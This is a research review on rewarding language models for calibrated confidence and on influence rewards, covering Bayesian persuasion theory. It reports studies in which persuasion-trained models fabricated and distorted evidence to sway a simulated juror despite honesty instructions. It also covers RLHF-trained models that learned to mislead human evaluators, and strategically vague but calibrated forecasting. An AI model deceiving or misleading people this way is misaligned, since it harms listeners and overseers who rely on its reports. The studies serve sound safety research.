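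The two copies were about equally accurate, at 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for the correctness reward. But RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, so its stated confidences were better calibrated and more informative. On mathematics, accuracy was again nearly equal (72.7% and 72.9%), ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.67.

The comparison favours RLCR in one respect, because the correctness-trained copy was never trained to state its confidence. The researchers only asked it for a number at test time. A tougher comparison is with a second model of the same size, trained separately to judge the first model's answers. On HotpotQA, this judge had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, slightly worse than RLCR. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's ECE and had a clearly better AUROC of 0.78, but RLCR has the advantage of needing only one model.

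Damani and colleagues tested the reward and the written analysis separately, and their results show that most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the length of its replies by more than half.

The model's operator can also use the trained confidence scores to choose among several answers to the same question, counting each answer as a vote weighted by its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues found that this picks the right answer more often than a simple majority vote does.

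Wu and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward equivalent to RLCR's and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The model was slightly more accurate than a copy trained only on correctness (39.5% against 36.1%), with a higher AUROC (0.90 against 0.79) and a lower score on a smoothed version of ECE (0.18 against 0.56).

Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 turns the Brier term into a logarithmic one with limits on the stated confidence. A model trained this way was better at avoiding errors when the operator allowed it to abstain, but equal weighting gave a better AUROC on two sets of slightly easier problems.

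The best-calibrated confidence on BeyondAIME came from the critic, a second network whose output the reader never sees. The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains the critic to predict how much reward each reply will get. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, that prediction estimates the probability that the answer is right. Wu and colleagues took the critic's value at the end of each reply, without asking the model for a number, and got a calibration error of 0.06.

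### Scoring the number alone

Another way to prevent deliberate failure is to fix the answer before scoring starts. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) let the model answer first and then treat that answer as part of the question. The model adds a confidence from 0 to 10, and training adjusts only how it chooses this number. The reward is a logarithmic score, with limits that keep it finite. Used alone, this kind of score destroyed accuracy in Tan and colleagues' experiments, but here the model can't learn to answer badly for a higher reward, because the reward isn't used to train the answering step.

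The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Before training, the model mostly rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10. Training reduced its ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The same network produces both the answer and the confidence score, so adjusting one could have disturbed the other. In tests on four more models, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

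Calibration improved less in some of those models. Qwen 2.5 3B still had an ECE of 0.15 after training, although its AUROC reached 0.91, the highest of all. Its confidence was usually higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, but still didn't closely match how often it was right.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains models without reinforcement learning. When a language model is about to state a percentage, it assigns a probability to every number it might write. ConfTuner takes these probabilities for the whole numbers from 0 to 100, calculates the Brier loss for each number, and averages the losses, weighted by the model's probabilities. Training directly reduces this average. If an answer has a 66.7% chance of being right, 67 has the lowest expected loss of any whole number, so the average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on 67.

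Training therefore takes little data and compute. ConfTuner needed 2,000 examples and four minutes on four graphics processors. Training on HotpotQA cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on new questions from that dataset from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model. A Qwen model's ECE fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, leaving it badly overconfident.

The Llama model's training also carried over in part to confidence expressed in words. When the researchers asked it to express its uncertainty without specifying a format, it wrote phrases like "I'm fairly certain". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then estimated the percentage each phrase implied. Based on these estimates, the trained model's ECE averaged 0.15 over five question sets, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model and 0.11 for ConfTuner's explicit numbers. A human reader might interpret the same phrases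 differently.

Methods that score only the stated confidence do not change the quality of the answers, so a developer who also wants better answers has to train for those separately. RLCR trains both the answers and the confidence at once.

### Obstacles to learning the right number

Even when a reward makes the honest number optimal, a model may never learn to state it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the replies it produces, so one that nearly always states 90% or more rarely discovers that 40% would have scored better on a hard question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models start out with confidence concentrated in this way, and proves that the concentration weakens the training signal. It proposes first training the model on example replies. The model learns the confidence from all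 the examples but learns the reasoning and answers only from the correct ones, so it sees low numbers attached to mistakes without learning to make those mistakes. ConfTuner avoids the problem because its loss covers all 101 numbers at once, including those the model is unlikely to write.

Learning to answer better can also make overconfidence worse. Suppose a model's more confident replies to a question are more often right, but its confidence is too high overall. Training for accuracy makes the confident replies more common, which raises average confidence. Training for calibration pushes average confidence down, and can do so by making those same replies rarer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that under these conditions the two objectives pull the model in opposite directions. Its proposed reward scheme penalises the plain distance between the stated confidence and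 a smoothed measure of accuracy. Tan and colleagues point out that this penalty is not a proper score.

This conflict might explain why RLCR doesn't always preserve accuracy as well as it did in the original experiments. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained several models on mathematics with RLCR and with a correctness reward. Accuracy with RLCR was lower by 2 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B, by 0.6 points for the newer Qwen 3 8B, and by more than 7 points (52.1% against 59.5%) for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. With k = 1, RLCR's reward gives no incentive to fail on purpose, so losses like these must come from how training proceeds rather than from what the reward makes optimal.

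RL-ARC is meant to reduce the loss of accuracy by having the model give two confidence scores, one for its answer and one for its reasoning. It adds two penalties to the RLCR reward. If the answer is right, the model loses reward in proportion to the squared gap between the two scores. If the answer is wrong, it loses reward in proportion to the square of its confidence in the reasoning. The Llama model's accuracy recovered to 56.7%, still lower than when it was trained with the correctness reward, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25, down from 0.29 with RLCR.

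Under this formula, the two added penalties together make the reward no longer proper for the answer confidence, although either penalty alone would leave the honest number optimal. The penalty for wrong answers lowers the reasoning confidence, and the penalty for a gap then lowers the answer confidence too. If the credence is 0.7, the best answer confidence to state is about 0.58 when both penalties have a weight of 1, and about 0.69 when both have a weight of 0.1.

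This built-in understatement doesn't seem to be the main reason RL-ARC improves calibration, though it could help by offsetting the models' overconfidence. On questions unlike those in training, Qwen 2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.20 with neither penalty, 0.16 with both, and 0.15 with only the penalty for wrong answers, which causes no understatement at the optimum. That last version was slightly less accurate than the full method.

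### Unfamiliar questions

Under a proper score, a model does best on the training questions by stating its actual credence. This doesn't guarantee that it will estimate its credence well on other questions, and in most of these studies calibration was noticeably worse outside the training domain. In the table below, RLCR's "without" figures come from a model trained on correctness, and the other studies' come from the model before any confidence training. Wu and colleagues' figures use the smoothed measure.

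| Method | Training questions | ECE on similar questions | Unfamiliar questions | ECE there, without → with confidence training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | HotpotQA | 0.03 | Six other sets | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| RLCR | Mathematics | 0.10 | Five other sets | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| Rewarding Doubt | TriviaQA | 0.02 | Medical exam questions | 0.45 → 0.11 |
| Rewarding Doubt | TriviaQA | 0.02 | Common-sense questions | 0.28 → 0.29 |
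| ConfTuner (Llama) | HotpotQA | 0.04 | Questions with popular misconceptions | 0.38 → 0.20 |
| Wu and colleagues | Mathematics | 0.18 | SimpleQA | 0.82 → 0.46 |

Confidence training usually helps even on unfamiliar questions, but an ECE of 0.2 is still large enough to mislead someone like the traveller, whose decision depends on the difference between 0.70 and 0.75. In the extreme case of SimpleQA, the model answered only 6% of the obscure factual questions correctly, and its stated confidence was still far too high. But its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 even though all its training had been in mathematics, which suggests that some ability to tell good answers from bad ones carries over. The critic, the best-calibrated source on BeyondAIME, had an error of 0.67 on SimpleQA.

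Damani and colleagues found another problem when they sampled several answers to the same question. If only one answer can be right, the confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 1. The RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions, so it was giving substantial confidence to contradictory answers, though less so than the correctness-trained model.

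A preliminary training stage can improve a model's calibration but reduce its accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained one model on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 before training it on mathematics. On unfamiliar questions, it had an ECE of 0.18, the lowest of any of their mathematics-trained models. But its accuracy on those questions was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR and 47.8% for the model before any training.

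### More than one number

A doctor given a single diagnosis with 40% confidence would also want to know the other possible diagnoses and how likely each is. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to replies that contain several answers, each with its own stated confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier loss. With three answers, each answer's Brier loss has a third of the weight of its correctness reward, which is well within the safe limit of k ≤ 1.

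On a set of medical cases, a model trained to give three diagnoses per reply had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 on its first diagnosis, about the same as a model trained to give just one. Its three diagnoses included more correct ones than three separate attempts by the single-answer model, but its first diagnosis was right less often (43% against 55%).

On the hard version of HotpotQA, the extension made calibration worse, raising the ECE of the first answer from 0.13 to 0.31. The model tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 1, as if one of them had to be right, but all three were wrong more than 70% of the time. Training could in principle have corrected this, but the model didn't try lower totals often enough to learn from them. On programming tasks, the single-answer version of RLCR barely helped, with an ECE of 0.53 compared with 0.56 for the correctness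 reward.

A model can also state its confidence in each step of a solution, which would help a reader find mistakes. Training data usually show only whether the final answer was right, so Wu and colleagues combine the step confidences into one overall number and apply the Brier reward to that. If they multiply the step confidences, a wrong ten-step solution with 80% on every step gets an overall confidence of 11%, which is suitably low even though no single step has a low confidence. If they use the lowest step confidence instead, the model can reach 11% only by giving at least one step a confidence of 11%. With GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct, using the lowest confidence gave an AUROC of 0.79 for individual steps, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 for the untrained model.

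### Confidence in larger models

The models trained in all these experiments had at most about nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. But Wu and colleagues also asked several large 2025 models to state their confidence on BeyondAIME. GPT-5 was right 68% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.16. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 54% of the time, with an error of 0.43, and its accuracy hardly varied with the confidence it stated. The small trained model had about the same calibration error as GPT-5 and was much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.71.

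Wu and colleagues tested how accurately large models report their confidence. On SimpleQA, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.78 when it reasoned before answering, not far behind GPT-5's 0.84, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was only 0.56. Claude's score makes the paper's conclusion that, among the large models tested, only OpenAI's could report their confidence accurately look too strong. Tests like these measure how good the stated numbers are, but they don't show whether a developer rewarded those numbers during training or the ability came from something else.

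## Rewarding a change in the listener's belief

An influence reward depends only on how far the listener's belief b moves towards a fixed conclusion, not on how accurate the stated number is. For example, the restaurant that pays for referrals gains whenever the traveller believes that a late train runs, whether or not one does.

What a model learns from such a reward depends on the listener. If the traveller adopts whatever number the chatbot states, the chatbot earns the most reward by always saying 100%, and its reports carry no information. If the traveller has worked out that this chatbot says 100% for every train, the reply has no effect, so b stays where it was before the question. Economists have also studied a listener who knows that the speaker has a motive and revises beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence), but still does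 what the speaker wants surprisingly often.

### Persuading a judge who knows the motive

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor facing a rational judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The judge sees that choice, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result truthfully.

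With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since guilt is less likely than innocence. With an investigation that always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty. But the prosecutor does best with a deliberately imprecise test, which comes back "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent people. After a "guilty" result, the probability of guilt is

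0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

which is just enough for a conviction. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants out of 100, despite knowing that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions.

The prosecutor has said nothing false, and could have described each "guilty" result as a 50% chance of guilt, which would have been well calibrated. But the judge gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

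When the judge acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent, and when she convicts, she is exactly at her threshold for convicting. Both follow from the prosecutor's aim. If a "guilty" result left the judge 60% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could loosen the test to flag more innocent people and still get a conviction from every "guilty" result.

### Finding the best policy with a graph

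Under Bayes' rule, the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it. In the example, she ends at 0 in 40% of cases and at 0.5 in 60%, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint on the prosecutor, since for any spread of beliefs with the right average, there is an investigation that produces it. The prosecutor's problem is then to choose the best spread of beliefs that averages 0.3.

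We can solve this problem with a graph that has the judge's belief on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. If an investigation leaves the judge with one of two beliefs, we draw a straight line between the points for those beliefs. The line's height at 0.3, the judge's belief before the investigation, is the prosecutor's average payoff.

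The line for full disclosure joins the points on the payoff graph at belief 0 and belief 1, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.3. The line from belief 0 to belief 0.5 is steeper and reaches 0.6 at that prior, higher than any other line. The greatest height at each prior traces the concave envelope, the lowest curve that never goes below the payoff graph and never bends upwards. Here the envelope is twice the prior up to 0.5 and stays at 1 from there on. The prosecutor gains from persuasion wherever the envelope lies above the payoff graph, which is at any prior between 0 and 0.5. At a prior of 0.1, the best policy gets a conviction 20% of the time.

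The shape of the payoff graph determines how much a speaker should disclose. If the graph is concave, disclosing nothing is best. If it is convex, as the curves behind proper scoring rules are, full disclosure is best. If it is a straight line, every policy gives the same average payoff. An influence reward equal to b has a straight-line graph, so a model with this reward would gain nothing on average from any policy, provided that the listener knew the policy and started from an accurate prior. The prosecutor gains from persuasion because the judge's decision changes abruptly at a threshold.

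### The assumptions that language models break

The prosecutor's result depends on commitment, meaning that the judge knows which investigation took place and the prosecutor can't alter its findings. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but they point to settings that come close to it. American prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial's design before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. The outcomes also stay the same under a weaker assumption, in which the prosecutor may withhold findings but the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the prosecutor presents.

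If the prosecutor can instead fabricate results, reporting "guilty" whatever the test finds, the prosecutor will always do so. A judge who understands this learns nothing from the report and acquits everyone, while a judge who still trusts it convicts everyone.

| Prosecutor's policy | What the judge thinks the policy is | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
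| No investigation | The same | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | The same | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Imprecise test, truthful report | The same | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Always report "guilty" | The same | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always report "guilty" | Imprecise test, truthful report | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker does at least as well by committing to a policy as by any other form of communication, so 60% is the highest conviction rate any prosecutor can get from a judge who knows the policy. The rate in the last row is higher because the judge is wrong about the policy.

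A language model is closer to the last row than to the third, because it can write any sentence, supported or not, and its reader can't inspect the policy that produced it. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play both sides of such games and added the commitment by stating it in words. They also note that a long series of encounters can partly replace the commitment, because each side gradually learns the other's strategy. Reinforcement learning against a fixed simulated listener removes this protection too, because the listener's trust never adjusts as the speaker's policy changes at every training step.

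### Training a small model to persuade

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built a training environment based on the theory. One model argues for a contested claim taken from online debates and similar collections. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, plays the listener and picks one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The reward is how far the listener moves towards support. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,700 such cases.

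In three-round conversations, the average movement rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. With a single message, it stayed close to zero. The trained model also moved two listeners that weren't used in its training more than it had before, though for one the increase was slight (0.80 to 0.86). The small model was still a weak persuader compared with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that moved the original listener by 1.27 points without any persuasion training.

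Cheng and You describe this as persuasion through selective disclosure, without deception. But the listener in their environment sees only the message, not the policy that produced it, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the message is true. They found that the models relied mostly on evidence, credibility and the impact of the claim. The "evidence" category can include invented statistics as well as real ones, so this finding doesn't show whether training made the arguments less honest.

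Cheng and You checked their simulated listener against people by asking 45 participants to review 149 transcripts. They report that the listener's changes of position were mostly reasonable in direction and size.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) proposes rewarding the speaker for each turn's change in a simulated listener's belief, measured from the listener's internal probabilities.

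### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

Researchers can tell whether a trained persuader makes things up only if they know what evidence it was given. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case has a fixed list of evidence. A model plays the prosecutor and argues for guilt over three rounds. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, plays the juror and states a probability of guilt after each round. The prosecutor's reward is the juror's final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

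The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and held back 100 cases for testing. They used two kinds of juror: a neutral one that starts at 0.5, and a stubborn one that starts at 0.1 and is instructed to demand strong, specific and corroborated proof.

Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. With the stubborn juror, the average rise in belief went from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The maximum possible rise is 0.9, so the juror ended up about 96% sure of guilt on average.

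The models also invented more claims. Against the stubborn juror, the number rose from about one per game before training to more than six after 100 training steps. In one case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the video was not technically possible at the time. The models distorted real evidence more often too, and they began telling the juror what to believe, for instance by announcing that the probability of guilt was now over 90%.

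The prosecutor fabricated evidence even though its prompt instructed it to be honest about what it presented. The juror's prompt stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true", so the juror was in the same position as the trusting judge. Making the juror stubborn made fabrication more common, because a stubborn juror doubted weak evidence but had no reason to suspect false evidence. A prosecutor with only a few weak items could persuade it by inventing strong ones. By the end of training, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained a fabrication, compared with 73% of games against the neutral one.

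According to the theory, if the juror had known the prosecutor's policy, and if 10% had been the right prior for these cases, its average belief would have stayed at 10%. That prior was probably somewhat too low, since the records may point to guilt much more often than that, and even the untrained models moved the juror a long way. So the rise in belief alone doesn't prove that the juror was misled, and the count of invented claims is stronger evidence that it was.

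That count comes from the same Qwen3.5-35B model that played the juror, now acting as an auditor. It listed every specific fact in the argument that matched nothing in the evidence, and it checked each game for 11 kinds of misconduct, including threats and misstating the burden of proof. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts in a sample of 30 games.

The trained models also invented more claims when they played a seller describing a house or a nutritionist giving advice, although they had trained only on criminal trials.

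Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games, adjusting for differences between cases, prompts and prosecutor models. The tactics most strongly associated with a higher final belief included false information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe, but also logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point for the listener). These correlations don't show what each tactic would achieve on its own, but they fit a simple account in which training rewarded anything that shifted the juror's belief and the models learned whatever was easiest to find.

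### Lying or mistaken?

When a model acting as prosecutor invents a witness, it may have a low credence that the witness exists. Its claim is then insincere, which Wei and colleagues call deception. The model may instead have lost track of what is in the evidence, so that its credence is itself wrong, which they call hallucination.

To tell them apart, the researchers collected claims that the models fabricated before, halfway through and at the end of training. They asked the models whether each claim was a true fact about the case. In one version, the model saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, the model was again playing the prosecutor, partway through the trial, and the judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer.

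Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise as false. But when given the same set of claims, later models were worse than earlier ones at recognising the false ones. Models also accepted more false claims in the courtroom version than in the plain one. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was hallucination, and that training had made the models less able to tell what the evidence contained.

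The plain version supports this conclusion better than the courtroom version. A model acting as prosecutor may tell the judge that an invented claim is true because it is confused, or because it is defending what it has already said. It has less reason to defend the claim when asked the plain question, and performance got worse there too. If this reading is right, the influence reward damaged the model's credences as well as its reports, and asking for its honest confidence afterwards would not fully undo the harm.

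### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies, all with the stubborn juror.

The simplest approach was to list permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt. Before training, this cut the number of forbidden tactics per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. First showing the models 614 example games without forbidden tactics helped more. With examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, the reductions were 45% and 16%. The forbidden tactics quickly returned once training on belief shift began, although models that had seen GPT-5.4-mini's examples still used somewhat fewer of them. Some models' written reasoning identified tactics as prohibited, but the models used them anyway.

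Changing the reward had a more lasting effect. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic that the auditor found in a game. With the prompt guidance in place, this cut forbidden tactics by 57% and 55%. The best combination they found also included GPT-5.4-mini's examples, which brought the reductions to 72% and 61%. The trained models then struck about the same balance between persuasion and honesty as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

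The models gained less persuasiveness over training with the penalty and the examples. The rise in the juror's belief grew by 31% and 49% for the two models, compared with 76% for the smaller model and more than 100% for the larger one under the original prompt with no penalty.

Under a penalty of this kind, a dishonest tactic still increases the total reward if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. The auditor marks false information only as present or absent, so six invented facts incur the same penalty as one. This may help explain why the penalty reduced coercive tactics more than distortions and fabrications.

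The hallucination finding suggested that the models might fabricate because they can't recognise fabrications, so the remaining remedy was to teach them to. The researchers added a second training objective, sorting real evidence from invented or altered evidence. The models became almost perfect at this but still used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Poor recognition therefore can't have been the main cause of their dishonesty. As long as invented evidence earned more reward, training favoured using it, even in a model that could spot it.

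All of these results come from small models and simulated jurors, and human jurors might have doubted the surveillance video. The pattern held when the prosecutor was a 14-billion-parameter model and when a different model played the juror, but in the main experiments the same type of model acted as juror, auditor and source of the penalty.

### Political persuasion with real people

The largest study with human listeners, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), used a milder form of influence reward. It had 19 language models try to change the views of nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The researchers then checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims, mostly with another language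 model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

In one part of the study, the researchers trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, a chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted change. This selection didn't alter the chatbot itself, but it favoured the same replies that a reward for changing the participant's mind would.

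For two open Llama models, this raised the average change of opinion by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Teaching the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, with no clear effect on persuasion.

The loss of accuracy was small compared with the sixfold increase in fabrication at the Old Bailey. Picking the best of a dozen ordinary replies applies much less pressure than a hundred steps of reinforcement learning, which can move a model towards replies it would almost never have written before.

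The two studies' findings also differ on whether falsehood helps persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims was the best predictor of persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Instructing a model to argue with facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but it also made the strongest models' claims less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But when the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, they found no evidence that false claims persuaded better than true ones after accounting for the total number of claims.

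So inaccuracy looks like a by-product of saying more, at least in politics, where a model can usually find real facts to support either side. The Old Bailey prosecutors had a short, fixed list of facts. Once they had used it, they could add evidence only by inventing it, and their juror was told to accept whatever they presented. Rewarding influence may therefore encourage fabrication most strongly when a model runs out of true material and the listener can't check its claims.

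Even as a by-product, errors can be common. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training method would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, with 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect on opinions remained a month later.

### When the reward is human approval

Few developers intend to train a model to persuade, but many train on human approval. Raters may approve of an answer because it convinced them it was correct, even if it wasn't. Approval can therefore act as an influence reward whose fixed conclusion is "this answer is correct".

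Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using rewards from models that imitated human judgements. In a second task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed two simple tests, much like the ones human evaluators tended to write.

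Training barely improved correctness, but it made people approve of the outputs more often. It also made mistakes harder to catch. The researchers measured how often evaluators, working for 3 minutes per question or 10 per program, accepted an output that was wrong:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
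| Story questions, general preference reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The story model's invented quotations and statistics became more convincing, and it picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder inputs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

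A later re-examination weakens the result on story questions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the stories. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward could reflect only how plausible an argument sounded.

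Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model, the full stories and some smaller corrections. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the failure to learn, and something else in the original set-up contributed to the rest. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two experiments. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that ordinary training brings it out strongly when the model and the reward both have access to the facts.

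## Why a calibrated speaker can still mislead

When a speaker has a reason to push its listener towards one conclusion, one safeguard is to record its stated probabilities and check them against the facts. This catches exaggeration, because a speaker that says 90% and is right half the time soon has a bad record. But it doesn't catch a speaker that withholds some of what it knows, because a less informative probability can still be exactly right on average.

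### Having one virtue without the others

A speaker can be calibrated, informative or sincere without being the other two. Suppose an expert gives the court a probability of guilt for each of the prosecutor's 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty.

| Expert | Credence | Report | ECE | AUROC | Average gap between report and credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only calibrated | Knows who is guilty | 30% for everyone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
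| Only informative | Knows who is guilty | 60% for the guilty, 50% for the innocent | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Only sincere | 80% for everyone | 80% for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The calibrated expert tells the judge nothing she didn't already know. The informative expert reveals who is guilty to anyone who has worked out the code, but a judge who takes the numbers literally and convicts at 50% will convict all 100 defendants. The sincere expert unintentionally misleads her just as badly.

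### What withholding detail costs

Suppose the expert knows who is guilty but wants as many convictions as possible, so it copies the results of the prosecutor's imprecise test. It states 50% for the 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and 0% for the other 40. These numbers are perfectly calibrated, and a judge who trusts them convicts 60 people.

The Brier score penalises this. The loss is 0.25 for each of the 60 defendants given 50% and 0 for the other 40, so the average is 0.15. Full disclosure would average 0, and stating 30% for everyone would average 0.21.

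The Brier loss splits into two parts here, as it did for a single claim. If r is the share of true claims among those given a probability q, the average loss is

average of (q − r)² + average of r(1 − r)

The first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains after the listener hears the report. Withholding detail increases the second term, which a calibration test doesn't measure.

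The judge still can't tell from a loss of 0.15 whether the expert is hiding something, because an honest expert who had only the imprecise test to go on would have the same record. AUROC wouldn't distinguish the scheming expert from an ordinary model doing its best, either. The expert's AUROC is 0.79, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, find that the AUROCs of language models' confidence signals on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

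Training with a proper score rewards a model for reporting all the information it has, even if nobody else can tell what that information is. The training compares the rewards for different reports by the same model, and a report that uses more of the model's information scores higher on average.

### Passing a calibration test for ever

In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) worked out how much an expert can gain while passing a calibration test. Each day the expert issues a forecast, and the listener checks the expert's past forecasts against past outcomes. If the record passes the test, the listener believes the new forecast and acts on it. If not, the expert incurs a penalty that day. The listener knows nothing else about the expert's strategy or about how the outcomes arise.

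In one of their examples, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. A truthful forecaster therefore says 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. These are the results for three forecasters over the same ten days, with the Brier losses added:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Rainy days after each forecast | Calibration test | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80% / 20% | 4 of 5 / 1 of 5 | Passes | 0.16 |
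| Vague | 60% / 40% | 3 of 5 / 2 of 5 | Passes | 0.24 |
| Extreme | 100% / 0% | 4 of 5 / 1 of 5 | Fails | 0.20 |

The calibration test accepts the vague forecaster and rejects the extreme one, although the extreme forecaster has the better Brier score.

The vague forecaster's "60%" days are a mix of "80%" days and "20%" days in a ratio of two to one. Jain and Perchet prove that when outcomes follow a statistically stable process, an expert can pass a calibration test in the long run with any mixture of this kind, and only with such mixtures. If the penalty for failing is also large enough, the expert's best long-run payoff equals a Bayesian persuader's. The expert doesn't have to make the persuader's commitment, because the track record takes its place.

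Mixing can involve stating the opposite of what one believes. In another example, a financial platform forecasts whether the market will rise, and its true probabilities are always 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer. With suitable weights on these two aims, its best policy is to announce only 15% and 85%. When the true probability is 5%, it says 15% eight times in nine and 85% once in nine. The platform is perfectly calibrated even though it badly misinforms its users on one day in nine.

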